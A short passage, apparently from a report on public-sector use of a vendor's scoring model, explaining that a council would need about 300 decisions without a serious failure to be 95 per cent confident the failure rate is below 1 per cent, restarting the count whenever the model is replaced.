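Finally, the council can count failures in use. It would need about 300 decisions without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious failures is below 1 per cent, and it would have to restart the count whenever the vendor replaced the scoring model.
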